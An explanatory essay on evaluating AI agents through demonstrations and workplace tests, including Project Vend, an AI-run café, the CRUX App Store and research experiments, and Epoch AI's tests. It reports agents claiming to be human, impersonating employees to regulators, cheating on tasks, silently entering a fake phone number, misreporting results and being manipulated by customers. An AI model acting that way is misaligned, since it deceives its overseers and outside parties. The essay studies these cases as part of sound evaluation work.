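Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the staff nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office's chat system. Andon Labs' employees restocked the shelves and played the wholesaler.

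The agent was good at finding suppliers for unusual products, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost because it quoted prices without looking them up. Customers also talked it into discounts. One of them questioned offering an employee discount when almost every customer was an employee. The agent then announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

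At the end of March 2025, the agent also started claiming to be a person and told customers it would wear a blue blazer to deliver their orders. Anthropic doesn't know exactly what caused this. The set-up was slightly deceptive, since Anthropic had told the agent it was communicating by email when it was using the chat system.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. The agent could now see what each item had cost, keep customer records and use a web browser. The business expanded to New York and London. Weeks with a loss became rare. One of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to research prices and delivery times before answering a request.

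Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, with less success. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. The two agents used the same model and had many of the same weaknesses. For example, both were willing to agree in advance on a price for a large January purchase of onions, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

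The agent remained easy to manipulate. One employee got it to accept, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the chief executive, and it then announced that a staff member had won the job. When Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try the system, they got it to give away all its products, according to Kapoor and colleagues.

The agent clearly got better at ordinary trade, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the newer models, because Anthropic also changed the tools, instructions and products. Anthropic notes that customers on its staff also got tired of pressing for deals, which may account for some of the fall in discounts. People also continued to deliver the goods, stack the shelves and get the agents out of bad agreements.

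### A store and a café

Andon Labs has since tried larger businesses. In April 2026 it opened a store in San Francisco run by a Claude-based agent called Luna. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the agent received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna hired the staff, who serve customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). It also made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders, including for candles. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

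The same month, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm under an agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini. According to Fortune (2026), the agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. It was worse at purchasing. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes an account in which it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, the agent suggested a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

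Early reports of the café's finances gave different impressions. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports earnings of 44,000 kronor in two weeks, about $330 a day. UNB's *AI agent runs experimental Stockholm café as experts raise concerns* puts sales at over $5,700 and adds that the café had spent a significant part of its budget of more than $21,000. Much of that money went on setting up the café, and some early customers may have come out of curiosity about the AI, so neither report shows whether the café can make a profit in the long run.

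PYMNTS also reports that the agent impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. For a real owner, this could be much more serious than a bad order of eggs, but it wouldn't show up in the sales figures.

Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that Andon Labs calls the café a "controlled experiment" and wants to see what ethical questions arise when AI employs people. The emails are a useful finding for that purpose, whether or not the café makes money. Measuring how well the agent manages would require a similar café with a human manager for comparison.

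Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes the café as its author's favourite test of whether AI can do messy, open-ended jobs. The author expects more tests like it, perhaps as repeated case studies. Andon Labs could at least see whether a newer model running the same café made the same mistakes.

### Clear goals and open-ended ones

Kapoor and colleagues survey several other demonstrations, four of which help to show where agents have done well and badly:

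| Project | Agents | Task or result | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Plays Pokémon | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Played Pokémon Red on a livestream | Stuck in one level for nearly 80 hours |
| AI Village | Several models, since April 2025 | Open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity and organising events | False statements, unproductive loops, attempts to send hundreds of unwanted emails |
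| Cloudflare's version of Next.js | Claude, February 2026, about $1,100 | Covered 94% of a popular web framework | Persistent security weaknesses |
| Training a transformer as a computer | Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, March 2026 | Claude Code succeeded with human guidance | Both agents failed and cheated when they worked alone |

The transformer experiment is especially informative because the researchers ran the same task with and without human help. They wanted the agents to train a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to work as a general-purpose computer. With a person guiding it, Claude Code produced a network that could solve multi-step calculations it had never seen in training. If the researchers had reported only this result, readers might have overestimated what the agent could do alone.

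According to later analyses, the Next.js project depended heavily on tests and infrastructure that people had already built for Next.js and for Vite, the tool the new version is built on. The low price therefore leaves out a lot of earlier human work, and the same method may not work for software without such tests.

Across these cases, agents could work alone for days towards a well-specified goal before they could reliably produce good work, use sound judgement or resist manipulation. The compiler agents had test suites, and the browser agents had published standards. The shopkeeping agents had a clear goal, profit, but couldn't quickly check whether a particular order would increase it. A clear goal was also not enough for a model from early 2025 playing Pokémon, which has a clear ending that most children reach in about 25 hours.

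Part of the difference may come from the age of the models, since Project Vend began about a year before the compiler. But the Stockholm café opened two months after Carlini published his results, and its agent still made basic mistakes. These cases can't provide success rates either, because people chose which projects to attempt and which to publish.

### Launch demonstrations

Product launch demonstrations need particular care because the company may control what viewers see. In December 2023, Google introduced its first Gemini models with a video in which Gemini seemed to hold a spoken conversation about live footage of a person's drawings and hand gestures. Google later acknowledged that it had given the model still images and typed prompts. The model could interpret the images, but the video gave a false impression of how quickly and naturally people could interact with it.

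A demonstration by an outside user can be more informative. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, had access to Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) reports asking it to turn a tiny USB keyboard with light-up keys into a game console, a task for which he knew of no public instructions. Fable read the code of the apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to use its lights, knob and joystick, and wrote six games. It succeeded on the first attempt, from a single prompt.

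Mollick also asked for a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about planned park and water projects before they went out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues.

Mollick, who often evaluates business plans, would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced this one. Fable estimated a 20% to 40% chance of success. Mollick stopped the project before launch because he worried it would take customers' money without giving them something worthwhile. The experiment is therefore good evidence about Fable's research and planning, but not about whether it could find and keep customers.

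His third task was to recreate a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, in a form that people would enjoy. Fable built a website covering the 35 major works on the reading list. Mollick checked it, partly with other AI models, and found no major errors. He thought the work would have taken people months.

The first version was accurate but dull, with fifteen weeks of lessons and tests. After Mollick complained, Fable made a childish game about ringing bells. It also wrote confident explanations of the poems that didn't take into account what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but hadn't caught any of them itself. Mollick wasn't sure how much to blame the model's judgement and how much his own instructions.

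## How a demonstration is validated

Readers of a demonstration may want to know whether the result is correct, whether the agent really produced it, and whether it would happen again. Good evidence on one of these questions can fail to answer the others. Kapoor and colleagues found that almost every demonstration they surveyed lacked a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human help, public logs, or an account of costs. They set up CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run demonstrations that provide all four.

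### Publishing an app

In the first CRUX experiment, in 2026, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. The team already had plenty of evidence that agents can write code, so they were mainly interested in the other steps, which include setting up security certificates, preparing screenshots, putting a privacy policy on a public web page, filling in compliance forms and dealing with Apple's reviewers.

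The experiment would count as a success if the app appeared on the App Store. The team also counted how often the agent needed human help, and separated help that any agent would have needed from help that this agent needed because of its own limitations.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold for long tasks. It controlled a virtual Mac and had email, GitHub and Apple developer accounts. The team told the agent that it was being evaluated, partly because models increasingly work that out for themselves. Telling it also let them explain that unnecessary requests for help would count against it, but that it could freely hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. Kapoor and colleagues argue that such awareness matters little in a test of ability, because an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can. That is true of the final result, but knowing the rules may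 still have affected how the agent behaved along the way.

Before the main run, the team did two dry runs, which exposed several faults in the scaffold. They stopped both before the submission stage to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. Preparing the whole set-up took about eight hours of human work and $50. Dry runs are especially useful when there is only one main run, because a software fault could ruin it. But an evaluator could also relabel a failed attempt as a dry run, so evaluators should report how many dry runs they did and where each one stopped, as this team did.

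In the main run, the agent took 45 minutes to build a breathing exercise app, publish its privacy policy, complete the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

### Five interventions and an invented phone number

The agent needed help five times. Two were due to Apple's security rules, which prevent software from clicking through sensitive steps such as two-factor authentication. For the third, someone had to restart OpenClaw after it crashed. For the fourth, the team had to approve the app's release, because Apple's policies require a human decision at that point. The team didn't count any of these four against the agent.

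They counted the fifth as avoidable. The agent couldn't find login details that the team had already given it, and asked for help. A team member suggested reusing the earlier details. The agent then searched its files and found a stored access key, which let it continue without logging in. Losing track of information in this way is a common problem in long tasks.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that classifying the crash as an infrastructure problem was a judgement call. The crash is weak evidence about what the model can do, but it would have stopped the work if a company had left the same agent unattended. They recommend recording when, why and how people step in, so that readers can decide which interventions to count for their own purposes.

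The count also left out a mistake. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent entered a fake one reserved for fiction and did not report this. Apple approved the app anyway, and the team found out only when they reviewed the logs later. Kapoor and colleagues think the agent may have done this because it detected that it was being evaluated. If so, counting requests for help has a drawback, since an agent can improve its record by guessing when it should ask. The team now recommends having a second agent monitor the first in real time, which might catch such a mistake before it reaches an outside party.

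The finished app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its App Store page has a screenshot with obvious formatting errors. Apple's approval is therefore only a rough sign of quality. Because the reviewers raised no objections, the experiment couldn't show how the agent would respond to a rejection.

The run cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. The rest was spent on checking whether Apple had made a decision, because the team had set the agent to wake every five minutes. The checks cost $35 an hour at first, which would have been $8,400 over ten days. Without being asked, the agent began delegating them to subagents and keeping shorter memory files, which reduced the cost to $3 an hour. After the initial set-up, someone who checked once a day could probably publish a similar app for little more than $25.

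A spammer could therefore submit apps in large numbers. The team told Apple's product security staff about the experiment four weeks before publishing the results. They also released the full logs.

### Whether the result is correct

Anyone can check that the app exists by downloading it. Scientific results are usually harder to check, but mathematics is a partial exception because a computer can verify a proof.

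In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three variables. It held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of variables. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the result came with a proof in Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof against the rules of logic. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

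The Lean proof settles whether the result is correct without anyone having to trust OpenAI or its model. People still need to confirm that the Lean statement matches the hypothesis, but that is far easier than checking the whole argument.

The proof would be just as valid if a person had suggested the key idea, so it can't show how much of the work the AI did. It also can't show how many other problems the AI tried without success. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) presents a separate refutation and states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input on October 16, ten days before OpenAI released its result. Two separate successes make a fluke less likely, but both are on the same problem, so they don't give a success rate for open problems in general.

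### Whether the agent did it

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reports an objection from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. He called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested.

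This objection is about where the idea came from and doesn't cast doubt on the enzyme system itself. If two groups found the same system, it is more likely to be real, although its function was still unknown in early October.

In The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026), Anthropic responded that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them. If both claims are true, the Copenhagen work is unlikely to have reached the agents through those conversations. But neither claim shows how much Anthropic's staff guided the search.

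The best evidence on that point would be a complete record of what people told the agents. It would have to start before the run, because the choice of databases and search targets can determine much of what a search finds. It would also have to cover what happened afterwards, since 950 agents may produce many candidates and a person may recognise the important one. Even an accurate list of interventions during the 21 hours could leave out the most important human contributions.

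### Whether it would happen again

Suppose an agent succeeds in all of n independent attempts at a task. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this is pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Successes in a row | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

The App Store experiment is in the first row. A single failure lowers the bound sharply, to only 61% for nine successes in ten attempts. Showing that an agent is highly reliable is therefore expensive. Fifty-nine runs of Carlini's $20,000 compiler project would cost about $1.2 million. Fifty-nine breathing apps would cost much less, but Apple's staff would have to review all of them.

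These bounds also assume that readers hear about every attempt. Suppose that 20 teams each try a task once, with a 10% chance of success, and publish only if they succeed. The chance of at least one published success is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

On average, two teams will succeed and 18 will fail, but readers will see only the successes.

Selective publication makes a success much less informative. If one team announces a single attempt in advance, an agent with a 50% success rate is five times as likely to succeed as one with a 10% rate. If 20 teams each try once and report only successes, at least one success is almost certain with the better agent and 88% likely with the worse one, so a reported success barely helps to tell them apart.

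Selective reporting is a practical problem for claims that AI can do research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections. Acceptance also depends partly on luck. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results suggest that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated. Sakana made its AI Scientist-v2 result easier to judge by disclosing that it had entered three papers in a workshop and that one had scored above the acceptance threshold.

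Repeating an expensive demonstration is often impractical, but announcing it beforehand and promising to publish the result either way costs almost nothing.

### An experiment in which the agents failed

Kirgis and colleagues' own study, published in July 2026, was the second numbered CRUX experiment. They wanted to test agents on research that no program can grade, so they took the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. Agents tried to answer them, and authors from the original papers reviewed the results. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the reviewers had spent months on the same problems.

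One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables of data receives data unlike what it was built for. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to cover its own usage, and additional credits for running experiments.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with reasonable ideas but dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although their own automated reviews kept recommending rejection. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, when they needed to rethink the research. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit.

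The agents did much better at engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly all the technical faults they met. This surprised the team's collaborators, who had recorded predictions beforehand. Nine of the eleven who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The same group gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept". Recording predictions in advance makes it harder for people to claim afterwards that they had expected the result.

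The team intervened three times. They fixed a bug in OpenClaw, gave the agents an extra 24 hours, and asked them to rewrite their papers because the drafts were hard to understand. The last two interventions helped with the research itself, since deciding when a paper is ready and writing it clearly are part of research. If the reviewers had accepted the papers, this help would have weakened the claim that the agents did the research alone. The papers failed even with the help, which makes the negative result more convincing.

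A few failures don't rule out a substantial success rate, however. If an agent fails in all n attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 63% for three attempts. In the third of the three full runs, GPT-5.6 Sol worked on one of the questions in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly all the same kinds of mistakes in that run's logs despite the different model and scaffold, which is stronger evidence than the number of failures.

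*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* also acknowledges that the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the problem. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study, adds that the team is known for its position in the debate over whether AI will soon automate its own improvement. The team recruited some collaborators who disagree with that position and released the reviews so that others could judge them. It also planned further tests with newer models. These tests matter because Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are no longer the strongest models available.

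### How benchmarks can understate ability

The agent would probably have failed an automated version of the App Store test. It would have got stuck because nobody was available to approve the two-factor authentication, and it would have scored the same as an agent that couldn't build an app at all.

Faults in a benchmark's tasks can have the same effect. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, where an agent has to help a simulated customer while following company policy. In nine of the 25, the official answer conflicted with the policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database or grading.

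The researchers measured the share of tasks that an agent gets right in all five of five attempts. Across 13 models, the average was 20.8% on all the tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, which implies an average below 2% on the flawed ones. The researchers began their search for flaws with tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing those would raise the average even if they were only difficult. But the researchers also checked the suspected errors by hand, so the flaws probably explain much of the difference.

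Benchmarks can also stop an agent too early. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model can use on each task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models with much larger limits than usual:

| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Larger limit | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
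| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

A low limit hides a lot of ability on some benchmarks and almost none on others. Newer models usually scored higher with the larger limits, so a benchmark that keeps its old limit may also understate progress.

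Some of these gains reflect generous scoring. McFadyen and colleagues let the models submit many answers and counted a problem as solved if any was right. In half the runs, they also told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. A user who doesn't know the answer can't give this feedback and may not recognise the right answer among several. The FrontierMath figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 12 problems.

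Averaging can hide new abilities even when the tasks and limits are fair. Suppose a new model solves a problem in two of five attempts, and no earlier model could solve it. On a benchmark of 100 problems, this raises the average by only 0.4 percentage points. McFadyen and colleagues avoid this by separately reporting "reach", the share of problems a model solves in at least two of five attempts, and "reliability", how often it solves the problems within its reach. They found that newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks they analysed this way.

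Demonstrations can avoid all three problems, but whether an obstacle is incidental depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Two-factor authentication is incidental for an evaluator testing whether an agent can prepare an app for publication, but not for one estimating the risk of app spam, because it is one of the defences the agent would have to get past.

### Limits that better reporting can't remove

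Kapoor and colleagues concede that nobody can exactly repeat a demonstration like theirs, because another attempt would involve different reviewers at Apple and different choices by the agent. Publishing the logs lets outsiders check the analysis, though not the run itself, and use the data for new research. For example, *Transect* (2026), a paper on keeping long agent runs observable, uses data from the shadow evaluations as a case study.

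Evaluators also can't be sure they have found everything important in the logs, even though the CRUX team spent over a hundred hours on the logs from the second experiment. Language models can help, but people still have to decide what to look for. The first step in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) is to define the purpose of the analysis.

The kind of mistake that matters most depends on the purpose of the search. In their paper on log analysis, Kirgis and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes a database. This is rare and easy to confirm by hand, so the search should flag anything suspicious and accept some false alarms. The invented phone number is a similar case. But an evaluator who wants to know whether a habit makes agents fail more often needs accurate labels for every run, and should check a model's labels against human ones on logs that were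 not used to write the instructions.

Demonstrations are also a poor way to rank agents, and Kapoor and colleagues leave ranking to benchmarks. They used a second model in the shadow evaluations to see whether the failures were specific to Claude and OpenClaw. Three runs were too few to show which model was the better researcher.

The hardest limit is that the environment changes. An agent with internet access can find more guides and examples each year, so a later success may reflect better information instead of greater ability. Publishing logs makes this worse, because a future agent could find the record of the first App Store run and follow the same steps. Unpublished research questions avoid the problem only until the papers come out. The next evaluation then needs new questions, which may be easier or harder. Princeton University says the CRUX team plans a new experiment every one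 to two months. These could reveal much about what agents can do in different fields, but if each experiment sets a different task, the results won't show how fast agents are improving.

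## Tests on work that organisations actually needed

An organisation can test agents on tasks that its staff already do, and repeat the same tasks with each new generation of agents. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) proposes this as a way to track automation. The researcher Anson Ho, who wrote it, is willing to give up some of the rigour and convenience of benchmarks to learn how agents do on messier work.

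Ho's main example of a benchmark's limits is GDPval. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched the professionals on it, yet AI's effects on the economy were still muted. Ho concludes that GDPval falls short as an early sign of automation. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because companies can be slow to adopt tools that work, as GDPval's designers expected.

### Three tasks from one researcher's job

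Ho picked three tasks that people at Epoch AI had done, mostly from his own work, and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get agents to do each one. A task counted as complete if he would use the result in practice. The agents failed all three.

The first task was to rebuild the interactive website for GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation, which has over forty parameters. Claude Code had access to the original website, the paper describing the model, and a description of the graphs it needed to make. It built a working site, but many of the site's predictions were far from the official ones, and someone who hadn't seen the original might not have noticed.

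The second was to write a newsletter article about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 the survey questions and results, and pointed it to earlier articles for style. The first draft had no graphs, skipped some of the questions and explained the results with unsupported claims. Ho made about forty comments over two rounds. The revisions fixed some problems but introduced new ones, and he decided he would rather start again.

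The third task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and to Substack, a newsletter service, which takes Ho about two hours. Claude's browser extension couldn't copy all the text, so it read the document one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, moved the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to over ten thousand subscribers.

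Ho also forecast when an agent would succeed:

| Task | Chance by the end of 2026 | Date by which he gives a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write the article, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish the article | 10% | Mid-2028 |

He finds writing an article easier than building the website, but he expected agents to take longer to learn it because good writing is hard to measure and developers can earn more from software. His forecasts are one person's guesses, but others can check them against later models, which makes an informal test like this more useful.

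Ho could have got better results with more effort, so his test measures what a busy user gets from an agent, which may be well below the agent's best performance. He doesn't expect to lose his job when agents can do all three tasks, because he would move on to other work. For example, if Claude wrote better podcast questions than Epoch AI's staff, the staff would still have to ask good follow-up questions during the conversation.

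### Eleven tasks and six models

In October 2026, Epoch AI tried the same idea on a larger scale in its Epoch Automation Reports. According to Mantell and Stewart, six leading models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about the same context a new employee would get, including its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

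Epoch AI scored the deliverables against rubrics listing what it would require of an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that the task was fine to automate. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, but Hong and colleagues would have rejected every deliverable or sent it back for revision if it had come from an employee.

The leading models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. They did worse when they had to use judgement or pick up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1, for example, had many samples of Epoch AI's graphic style, but its graph held too much information to communicate clearly. An Epoch AI designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

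### Why 65% of a rubric is still a failed task

One mistake can ruin a deliverable that is mostly good. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own token limit had caused them. Tidy code and a clear write-up might earn points on a rubric, but they don't make a false conclusion useful. The mistake also takes a lot of work to catch, because the finding looks plausible until someone examines the runs.

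An average rubric score therefore says little about how many deliverables are acceptable. Suppose a deliverable has to meet ten requirements, and an agent meets each one with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all ten is r¹⁰:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

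Real requirements aren't independent, since an agent that has understood the task will tend to meet many of them together. If every deliverable met either all the requirements or none, an average of 65% would mean that 65% of the work was acceptable. The same average can go with almost no usable work or with a lot of it, so evaluators should report both the average and the share of deliverables that are acceptable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a large gap between the two on the business school cases.

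The table also shows how usefulness could rise suddenly. Someone who needs finished work gains little when the success rate per requirement rises from 65% to 80%, but a great deal when it rises from 90% to 99%.

Hong and colleagues warn that the models may have earned their points on the easier requirements. For instance, models can suggest promising research directions but struggle to turn them into experiments that someone could run. The last 35% could therefore be much harder than the first 65%. Work that fails the standard can still save time, but a person has to find and fix the mistakes.

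Epoch AI removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates this step in its daily work. Such a change in an employer's own practice is better evidence of automation than any rubric score, but the 65% average doesn't include the chart task. If the 11 remaining tasks carry equal weight, adding the chart task with a score of 100% would raise the average to only about 68%. More importantly, it would raise the number of tasks an agent could take over from none to one. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks this way, the list of removed tasks may become a better record of progress than the average.

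In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on tests of these two newer models and four others. None of the six met the standard for employees, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A pass-or-fail result is right for deciding whether to hand over a task, but it can't show whether the newer models came closer to passing.

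### Grading by an employer's own standards

People at Epoch AI know how they would use a report or a graphic, while an outside expert would have to guess. They also know the organisation's preferences, which even a new employee would have to learn. Their verdict is therefore good evidence about work at Epoch AI.

It is weaker evidence about other workplaces. A different organisation might have accepted Fable 5.1's crowded graph. Graders who know the house style may also reject an unfamiliar approach that would serve readers just as well. Ho had the same difficulty in an extreme form, since he was judging Claude's version of an article he had already written. A blind comparison that included work by new employees could help distinguish poor quality from unfamiliar style.

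The rules may also have been stricter for the models than for staff. Ho usually gets many comments on his drafts, but the models in the October report had to succeed without any. His experience with Opus 4.5 suggests that comments don't always help enough, though newer models may make better use of them.

The small number of tasks is another limit. By the same 95% bound as before, an agent that produces no acceptable work on 11 independent tasks could still have a true success rate as high as 24% on similar tasks. The tasks also aren't a random sample of the organisation's work. Ho chose tasks that he expected to be relatively difficult for AI, and the October report left out one that a model could do. So the results can't show what share of Epoch AI's work agents could take over, let alone the share at a hospital or an insurance company.

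Ho suggests that economists, lawyers and people in other fields each test agents on three of their own regular tasks. Testers would apply different standards, so an average of their results would mean little. But if agents failed for the same reasons in many workplaces, one organisation's preferences would be unlikely to explain those failures.

### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports results from the company's own workplace. Published in September, it announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

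OpenAI published more detailed results in November in a second post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

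The 46% is how often agents finish alone, while the September claim about tasks that take a few days is about what a system can do with a person directing it, so the two don't conflict. The difference between kinds of task is more useful to a manager than the overall rate, because a manager could reasonably let an agent check training runs but would need to supervise its inference code closely.

OpenAI's own researchers do the work, using agents that run on its models, and the company reports the results. It also sells these agents and had publicly set itself the September goal, so it has reasons to present the results favourably. But it has published a 75% failure rate on an important kind of work, and it warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its measures of agent use because AI research has many possible bottlenecks. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and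 judge which results to pursue.

Agents did much worse in an outside test of a whole research project. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe asking agents to discover a training method as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. In the original method, a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved only 15% of its performance gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test compared agents with only one paper, so it can't give a general success rate. But its result is consistent with OpenAI's if agents can complete many of the smaller tasks in a research project before they can come up with its central idea.

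### Freelance work that a client would accept

Freelance projects let researchers test agents on work for many clients. The Remote Labor Index, developed by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, has 240 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article about the index, reports that the projects cover 23 fields and are worth over $144,000 in total, or about $600 each. Half of the projects took the freelancer at least 11.5 hours.

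Each project includes the client's brief, any input files, and the deliverable a professional produced. Human evaluators compare the agent's deliverable with the professional's and consider whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The main result, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

This standard allows no partial credit. In *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*, Dunham (2026) quotes Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a researcher at Scale AI, who gives the example of a window design that nobody will pay for if the dimensions are wrong, however attractive it looks.

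The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes several projects. In one, the agent receives a scanned floor plan, photos and measurements, and must produce an accurate plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its actual 3D model was malformed. In another project, the agent must redesign an engagement ring around a stone with a different cut. Fable 5's ring was much better than those from earlier models, but the prongs were still too crude for professional work.

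The best rates have risen quickly:

| Agent | Automation rate | Equivalent number of projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, the leader in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The first figure published for Fable 5, in July 2026, was 16.1%. It covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation. The later figure of 15.8%, for all 240 projects, is consistent with three more successes on the remaining 22. Anthropic has released stronger models since then, so this rate probably understates what agents can do now.

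The rise since 2025 also reflects better set-ups. The three newest entries ran in stronger scaffolds, with up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with over 30 professional applications. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent the work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. These changes make the results a better estimate of what the models can achieve, but the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the models.

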